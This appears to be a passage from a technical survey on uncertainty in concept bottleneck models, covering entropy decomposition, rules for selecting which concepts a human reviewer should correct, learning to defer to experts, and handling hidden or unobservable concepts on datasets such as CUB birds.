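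For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five scores for grey legs were 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. Their mean is 0.52, so the total entropy is 0.69 nats, of which 0.22 is aleatoric and 0.47 epistemic. Five scores of 0.52 would have the same total entropy but no epistemic part. The model misidentified the ani as a shiny cowbird. Replacing the five leg scores with their mean removed 0.18 of the epistemic uncertainty about the species.

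Across the test set, epistemic uncertainty about the species correlated with whether the prediction was correct at −0.46 to −0.48. At the ensemble's error rate, this means a wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a correct one about 82% of the time. This result is stronger than CREDENCE's on restaurant reviews, although the tasks differ. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez did not compare disagreement among the ensemble's members with the ordinary confidence of the averaged prediction, so how much disagreement adds is unknown.

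Mukherjee and colleagues compared CREDENCE with evidential and probabilistic models as well as ensembles. The table gives the correlation between uncertainty and errors in the final label.

| Method | Restaurant reviews | Emotions | Toxicity | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network without concepts | 0.142 | 0.031 | 0.134 | 0.156 |
| Probabilistic concept model | 0.156 | 0.048 | 0.171 | 0.252 |
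| Ensemble of concept models | 0.189 | 0.052 | 0.184 | 0.274 |
| CREDENCE, same-sized encoder | 0.287 | 0.071 | 0.267 | 0.342 |

The evidential network did worst on all four datasets. The comparison does not cover evidential models that predict concepts, such as evi-CEM.

#### Checking that the concept still means what its name says

Uncertainty about a concept is of little use if the model's output no longer represents that concept. To check for this, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez paired each concept predictor with a task predictor from a separately trained model. On CUB, the swap lowered species accuracy only slightly, from 70.7% to 70.2%.

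When the weight of the concept loss was reduced to a hundredth, models trained on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes still classified 99.6% of the pictures correctly, but their concepts matched the concept labels only 51.6% of the time, about as often as coin flips would. After the swap, accuracy fell to 20.5%. Each model had evidently learned its own code for the bottleneck, which a calibration measure for the final label would not have revealed.

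The swap cannot reveal a shortcut that every predictor learns. All five bird models were trained on species-level labels, so they could all infer leg colour from plumage and still be interchangeable.

### Which tests each family has faced

In the table, a dash means that the main papers on these models report no such test.

| Family | Calibration | Evidence hidden | More training data | "Not visible" labels | Unfamiliar inputs | Uncertainty and errors |
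|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic embeddings (ProbCBM) | – | Yes, with conflicting results | – | – | Colour shifts only | Yes |
| Evidential concept models (evi-CEM) | – | – | Only in models without concepts | – | Only in models without concepts | Only for wrong training labels |
| Ensembles and intervals (CREDENCE, five predictors) | Yes, for CREDENCE | – | – | Text only | – | Yes |
| Linked concepts (*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*) | Yes | – | – | – | – | Only through interventions |
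| Gaussian processes (VH-CBM) | Yes | – | Accuracy only | – | – | – |
| Three-valued outputs | Coverage only | Vision-language models only | – | Vision-language models only | – | Yes |

Evidential concept models have the largest gap between what they are designed to do and what researchers have tested. They are the only family designed to give separate estimates of ignorance and conflict for each concept, but the table includes no test of whether covering the part of an image that shows a concept raises that concept's uncertainty mass. Researchers could run this test on birds without new annotation, because CUB has included body-part locations and "not visible" codes since 2011.

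## Choosing which concepts to hand to a person

A reviewer may have time to check only five of a model's 112 concepts. Most published methods start with the concepts whose predictions are most uncertain. This works better than a random order, but it doesn't account for whether an answer would matter or whether a person could give one.

### What a question is worth

Asking a person about a concept takes time or money, and the answer may be wrong. The question is worth asking only if some answer could change the final label. Suppose a model gives a bird a 60% chance of being species A and a 40% chance of being species B. The table shows three concepts that a reviewer could check. The gain is the expected rise in the share of correct labels if the reviewer always answers correctly.

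| Concept | Concept score | Chance of A if present | Chance of A if absent | Entropy of the score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forked tail | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| White throat | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.97 bits | 16 points |
| Buff legs | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.29 bits | 4.7 points |

Before any questions, the best guess is A, which is right 60% of the time. The tail is the most uncertain concept, but asking about it gains nothing because A remains the best guess whether or not the tail is forked. A white throat changes the best guess to B, so asking about the throat raises accuracy to 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 76%. Buff legs would change the probability of A the most, but the legs are buff only one time in twenty.

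Choosing by uncertainty would select the tail, by effect on the label the legs, and by expected gain the throat. Costs can also change the order. If judging the throat takes a specialist who costs five times as much, judging it gains 3.2 points per unit of cost, compared with 4.7 for the legs, so the legs should come first.

Wrong answers from the reviewer quickly reduce the gain from asking. If the reviewer is right about the throat 80% of the time, asking gains only 5.6 points. If they are right 60% of the time and the model treats every answer as fact, accuracy falls to about 55%, which is worse than not asking.

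### Selection rules

Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several rules for choosing the next concept to correct. Random order was the baseline, and the simplest alternative was to choose the concept whose score is closest to 0.5.

The other rules take the final label into account. The contribution rule multiplies a concept's score by how steeply each label's output changes with that score, then adds up the absolute values. A concept with a score of 0.05 therefore tends to rank low, even if finding it present would determine the label. The expected-change rule calculates how far the label probabilities would move if the concept were present and if it were absent, then averages the two results, using the concept score as the probability of "present". The expected-entropy rule averages how much less uncertain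 the label would become in each case, using the same weights.

The expected-change and expected-entropy rules are identical when the current label probability is the average of the probabilities after each answer. This is true in the example, where both give about 0.001 bits for the tail, 0.19 for the throat and 0.06 for the legs. They can differ in practice because many models put the concept score straight into the task predictor instead of averaging over "present" and "absent".

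*Measuring What Matters* includes the cost of each question and chooses the concept with the highest value of

q(1 − q) × |h₁ − h₀| / cost,

where q is the concept score and h₁ and h₀ are the label probabilities with the concept set to "present" and "absent". With equal costs, this gives 0.010 for the tail, 0.120 for the throat and 0.029 for the legs. Questions stop when the label is certain enough for the model to decide alone, when no unchecked concept would change its probability, or when the budget runs out.

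The CooP rule in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) adds its terms instead of multiplying them. It scores a concept by its entropy plus its effect on the label minus its cost, with weights tuned on held-out images. As printed, the formula for the effect on the label averages the label's probability over both answers before comparing it with the current value. In the example, that average is 0.60 for all three concepts, the same as the model's starting value, so the term would be zero even for the throat. Measuring the change for each answer before averaging would fix this, and is probably the intended formula.

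Asking about concepts in the same order for every image is much simpler. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks concepts by how relevant they are to the label and how little they repeat each other. On photographs of celebrities' faces, correcting three of the 40 concepts brought accuracy close to 100%. When a few concepts nearly determine the label, a rule that adapts to each image can improve accuracy only a little.

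### How much the order matters

On the CUB bird photographs, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 concepts in random order to halve the species error, but only 12 when they started with the most uncertain. This overstates the saving for a real reviewer, because the 112 yes-or-no concepts come from 28 questions, and someone who reports that a wing is black has also ruled out the other colours. When they corrected all the concepts from one question together, they needed 11 questions to halve the error in random order and 7 with the most uncertain first.

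The best rule depended on the data. On the skin photographs in SkinCon, the expected-change rule did best, but its lead over random order was smaller than the best rule's lead on CUB. In simulated data, the expected-entropy rule went from worse than random to the best practical rule as the number of classes with similar concepts increased. A rule that corrected the largest concept errors first did exceptionally well on every dataset, but it requires the true answers in advance. Its results show that uncertainty only roughly indicates where the errors are.

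Rules that try every answer also take more computing. With 112 concepts, the expected-change rule runs the task predictor 226 times. The task predictor is often a single linear layer, so these runs should still cost far less than an expert's time.

Corrections can also increase error. On SkinCon, they raised the average error whenever the task predictor was trained on predicted concepts instead of true ones, regardless of which rule chose the concepts to correct. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports a similar effect in standard models and attributes it to extra information in the concept scores. Replacing a score with 1 or 0 removes that information, which can hurt predictions if the task predictor has learned to use it.

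Chauhan and colleagues tested CooP on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays. It clearly outperformed the best fixed order on all three, and much of the benefit came from the first five questions. The paper reports the gain from five questions as 5–10% in one place and 20–25% in another, so its size is uncertain. On birds, choosing questions by entropy alone or by effect on the label alone beat the fixed order, and combining the two worked better still.

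For the chest X-rays, the researchers consulted medical experts and assigned effort scores of 1, 3 and 10 to findings that were very easy, moderately difficult and very difficult to judge. Including these scores gave better results for the same total effort.

#### Regions and evidence as guides

Kim and colleagues tested whether the size of ProbCBM's regions is a good guide for interventions. They grouped the bird concepts by question and first corrected the group that contained the largest region. A correction replaces the model's sampled points with the anchor for the right answer, so the concept's uncertainty drops to zero. Species accuracy rose faster than when they corrected groups in random order, and it eventually reached 100%. Uncertainty about the species also fell as they corrected more groups.

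Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on skin photographs with evi-CEM, asking first about the concept with the highest uncertainty mass u. The AUC for diagnosis rose faster than with random order. In one example, correcting one concept changed the diagnosis from "non-neoplastic" to the correct "benign".

Neither experiment shows that a separate uncertainty signal is better than the concept score for choosing questions, because both compared it only with random order. In a perfectly trained evi-CEM, sorting concepts by u would give the same order as sorting them by how close their scores are to 0.5. A fairer test would compare the two orders on the same model.

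#### Why hidden parts look like good questions

In these bird experiments, the simulated person answered with the species-level labels, so enough answers identify the bird. This explains how accuracy could reach 100%, and it also makes hidden parts look well worth asking about. In an example from Chauhan and colleagues, CooP asks about a shadowed undertail and the shape of closed wings. They present these as better questions than ones about visible parts because the model cannot infer the answers from the image. The simulated person could always answer them, but a real person looking at the same photograph probably couldn't.

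Species-level labels can even penalise a correct answer. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones. For those few, Shin and colleagues found that intervening reduced the error only if it changed the underparts to black, even though the photograph shows white.

### Corrections after noisy training

Wrong training labels create more errors for people to correct. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly flipped a share of the concept and species labels in CUB before training. They then corrected five or ten concepts per test image, chosen at random or starting with the most uncertain. The table gives species accuracy in percent.

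| Labels flipped | No corrections | 5 at random | 5 most uncertain | 10 at random | 10 most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 75.6 | 81.8 | 76.8 | 87.0 |
| 20% | 50.3 | 56.2 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 82.0 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 10.7 |

With 20% of the labels flipped, ten well-chosen corrections more than made up for the lost accuracy. But when 40% were flipped, even correcting all 112 concepts raised accuracy only to 53.1%, well below that of the cleanly trained model without corrections. The task predictor had also learned the wrong weights, which correcting its inputs cannot fix.

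The damage was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts. With 20% noise, the model was right about these only 66% of the time, compared with 99% for the rest. Within this group, the concepts that lost the most accuracy tended to have higher uncertainty, which helps explain why uncertainty was a good guide. The other concepts showed no consistent relationship between accuracy loss and uncertainty.

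Tests that randomly flip concept labels favour choosing concepts by uncertainty, because similar images end up with different labels for the same concept, which pushes its score towards 0.5. Choosing the most uncertain concepts would not find consistent errors, such as redness that annotators overlook on dark skin.

Park and colleagues also inserted wrong reviewer answers on purpose. Models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy from a few of these mistakes, but models trained on noisy labels, which most need correction, lost much more.

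### One answer that updates several concepts

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* uses its joint normal distribution over concept logits to update related concepts after each correction. Suppose that the logits for "yellow breast" and "yellow belly" each have variance 1 and that their correlation is ρ. Once the breast's logit is known to be η, the belly's logit has

mean = (belly's old mean) + ρ(η − breast's old mean), variance = 1 − ρ².

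If both means are 0 and ρ is 0.8, learning that the breast's logit is 2 moves the belly's mean to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and cuts its variance to 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The belly's average score rises from 0.50 to about 0.82 without any input about the belly itself.

When a person answers "present", the model has to convert the answer into a logit. Standard models that work with logits use the 95th percentile of the logits in the training data. If the model's own logit was already higher, confirming the concept lowers that logit. The stochastic model instead chooses the logit that best fits the answer within a 99% confidence region. In the example, that logit is 2.58, which raises the belly's score to about 0.87.

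*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* objects that this updates the other concepts from a chosen logit instead of from the person's answer. The difference can be large. The stochastic model assumes that a concept with logit η is present with probability σ(η), so "present" is only weak evidence of a high logit. Applying Bayes' rule to the answer in the example gives the belly a score of about 0.57 instead of 0.87.

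The hidden classes in the latent class model make an exact update possible. In the paper's illustration, earrings and necklaces are both typical of someone who is dressed up, so three in four people with earrings wear a necklace, but only one in four people without earrings does. An answer about the earrings therefore changes the probability of a necklace. Interventions were most effective with this model on all four datasets in the paper.

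With its approximate update, the stochastic model gained accuracy faster than ordinary and concept embedding models on birds and on small photographs of objects and animals, especially after a few corrections. Correcting the most uncertain concepts first worked much better than correcting concepts in random order, though random corrections also helped.

#### Inferred is not observed

Updating linked concepts means asking the person fewer questions but, as in energy-based models, it can obscure which concepts were visible in the image. If the belly is behind a branch, learning the breast's logit still cuts the variance of the belly's logit from 1 to 0.36, but only because the two usually match.

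A task predictor that gives the inferred belly its full weight may also count the same observation twice. Because the inference moves the belly's score further from 0.5, the belly drops in the ranking of concepts to ask about next, although it may be what distinguishes this bird from a similar species with a white belly.

Developers could label each concept's value as "seen by the model", "supplied by a person" or "inferred from other concepts". They would still need a reliable visibility signal to label a value as seen, because the model's first score may itself be a guess based on the plumage.

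### Learning when a person is the better judge

A model's uncertainty about a concept does not show whether a particular expert would do better. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) train the model to take the expert's error rate into account. This approach, called learning to defer, needs both the expert's answers and the correct answers for the training examples. The expert's answers are fixed, and the model learns when to rely on them.

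For each concept, the model can answer "present", "absent" or "defer". The final label has its own "defer" option, which depends on the concepts. The ideal loss for each concept and for the label is

- 0 if the model answers and is right,
- 1 if the model answers and is wrong,
- λ if it defers and the expert is right,
- λ + 1 if it defers and the expert is wrong.

The penalty for asking the expert is λ, so the best policy is to defer whenever the model's chance of being wrong exceeds the expert's by more than λ. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being wrong and the expert errs 10% of the time, deferring is worthwhile when λ is below 0.20.

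This loss is hard to minimise directly, because small changes to a network's weights usually leave a yes-or-no outcome unchanged. Pugnana and colleagues use a smooth substitute that treats "defer" as an extra class. In its simplest form, training rewards the correct answer on every example and also rewards "defer" whenever the expert was right. If a concept is present in 70% of similar images and the expert is right about 90% of them, the best outputs for "present", "absent" and "defer" are in the proportions 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, so the model defers. A second version adds the penalty λ. The researchers prove that minimising either version also minimises the corresponding ideal loss, provided that the concept and label predictors don't share parameters.

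Adding up a separate loss for each concept ignores how the concepts affect the label. In the example with species A and B, the model has a 50% chance of being wrong about the tail and a 40% chance of being wrong about the throat. With an expert who errs 10% of the time and a λ of 0.35, it would hand over only the tail, the one concept that cannot change the label. Learning to defer accounts for the expert's skill, but on its own it does not identify which concept is most useful to ask about.

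#### Handing over the final label

Deferring the final label to a person helps when the concepts don't determine it. Pugnana and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs labelled by people. Its 16 concepts cannot separate deer from cats, for example, so even perfect concept answers would leave some labels undecided. The researchers assumed that people always got the concepts right.

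With no penalty for deferring to a person, the full model, which could defer both concepts and the label, reached 98.4% accuracy and still chose about 82% of the final labels itself. Accuracy was 91.9% when it could defer only the label and 90.7% when it could defer only concepts. An ordinary network that could defer reached 94.7%. With the penalty λ set to 0.5, deferring was seldom worthwhile, and the full model's accuracy fell to 82.9%.

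#### When the expert makes mistakes

For CUB, the researchers simulated fallible experts by turning the annotators' certainty ratings into random answers, some of them wrong, but assumed that the expert always knew the species. When the penalty for deferring was low, the model handed over almost every species label and was nearly always right, so we can learn little about the concepts from that accuracy. At a λ of 0.10 it predicted about 75% of the species labels itself, and at 0.50 about 89%.

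Being able to defer concepts made no clear difference to species accuracy in this test. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%, and the full model did no better than a version that could defer only the species. A good system should behave this way when the person is no better than the model. The result also suggests that the large gains in other CUB experiments depend on people who never make mistakes.

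One example shows a Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow partly hidden by grass. The model deferred five of its 112 concepts to an expert, including ones about the underparts behind the grass and the barely visible back. Some of the expert's answers were wrong, but together they corrected the predicted species. Because the answers were simulated, the example does not show that a real birdwatcher could have judged those parts from the photograph.

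Pugnana and colleagues considered only one expert at a time and assumed that asking for a concept costs the same as asking for a final label. In a clinic, a nurse might judge some findings as accurately as a specialist for much less money. The method would then have to choose whom to ask as well as what to ask.

### When the person cannot tell either

If grass hides a bird's legs in an image, the reviewer can't see them either. Collins and colleagues point out that even an expert may not know the answer in such cases, and that concepts that are hard for the model may also be hard for people. A reviewer who is forced to choose "present" or "absent" has to make a claim about the bird that the image doesn't support.

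Shin and colleagues measured the harm from recording "cannot see" as "absent". They used only CUB images for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so interventions should have changed nothing, but setting hidden concepts to 0 raised the species error to more than seven times its original level. For example, when a black tern's wings were hidden, the concept for black wings was set to 0, even though black wings help to identify the species.

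A value of 0.5 is safer but still wrong for most concepts. If one bird in twenty has buff legs and the model's score is 0.05, replacing it with 0.5 makes buff legs ten times more likely, although the reviewer has reported no sign of them. When the reviewer answers "cannot see", it is usually better to keep the model's score, mark the concept as unobserved and move on to another question. Dempster's rule gives the same result, because an answer that puts all its mass on "either" leaves the existing masses unchanged.

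The reviewer's answer should still change how the explanation presents the score. If the model reported strong evidence against buff legs and the reviewer says the legs are hidden, the evidence probably came from the plumage. The explanation could then list leg colour as a guess.

Partial answers are useful too. A reviewer may see enough through the grass to rule out black legs but not enough to tell buff from red. If the probabilities were 0.3 for buff, 0.5 for red and 0.2 for black, ruling out black raises buff to about 0.38 and red to about 0.62. A form that accepts only a single colour or "cannot see" would lose this information.

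#### Choosing questions that a person can answer

The expected gain from a question should account for the chance that the person can answer it. In the example with species A and B, asking about the throat gains 16 points if the reviewer can see it. If the bird has turned away and the reviewer has only a 20% chance of seeing the throat, the expected gain falls to 3.2 points. Asking about the legs, which are plainly visible, gains 4.7 points, so the legs become the better choice.

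A single uncertainty score may give the same rank to the legs of the bird in the grass and the legs of the specimen in the drawer, although a reviewer can judge only the specimen's legs. A separate estimate of visibility would rank the specimen's legs first for review.

CUB's "not visible" codes could supply that estimate. Learning to defer could use the same codes if the training data included "cannot tell" as one of the expert's answers and that answer was scored as no help. Deferring a hidden part would then add the penalty λ without improving the answer, so the model should learn to stop deferring it.
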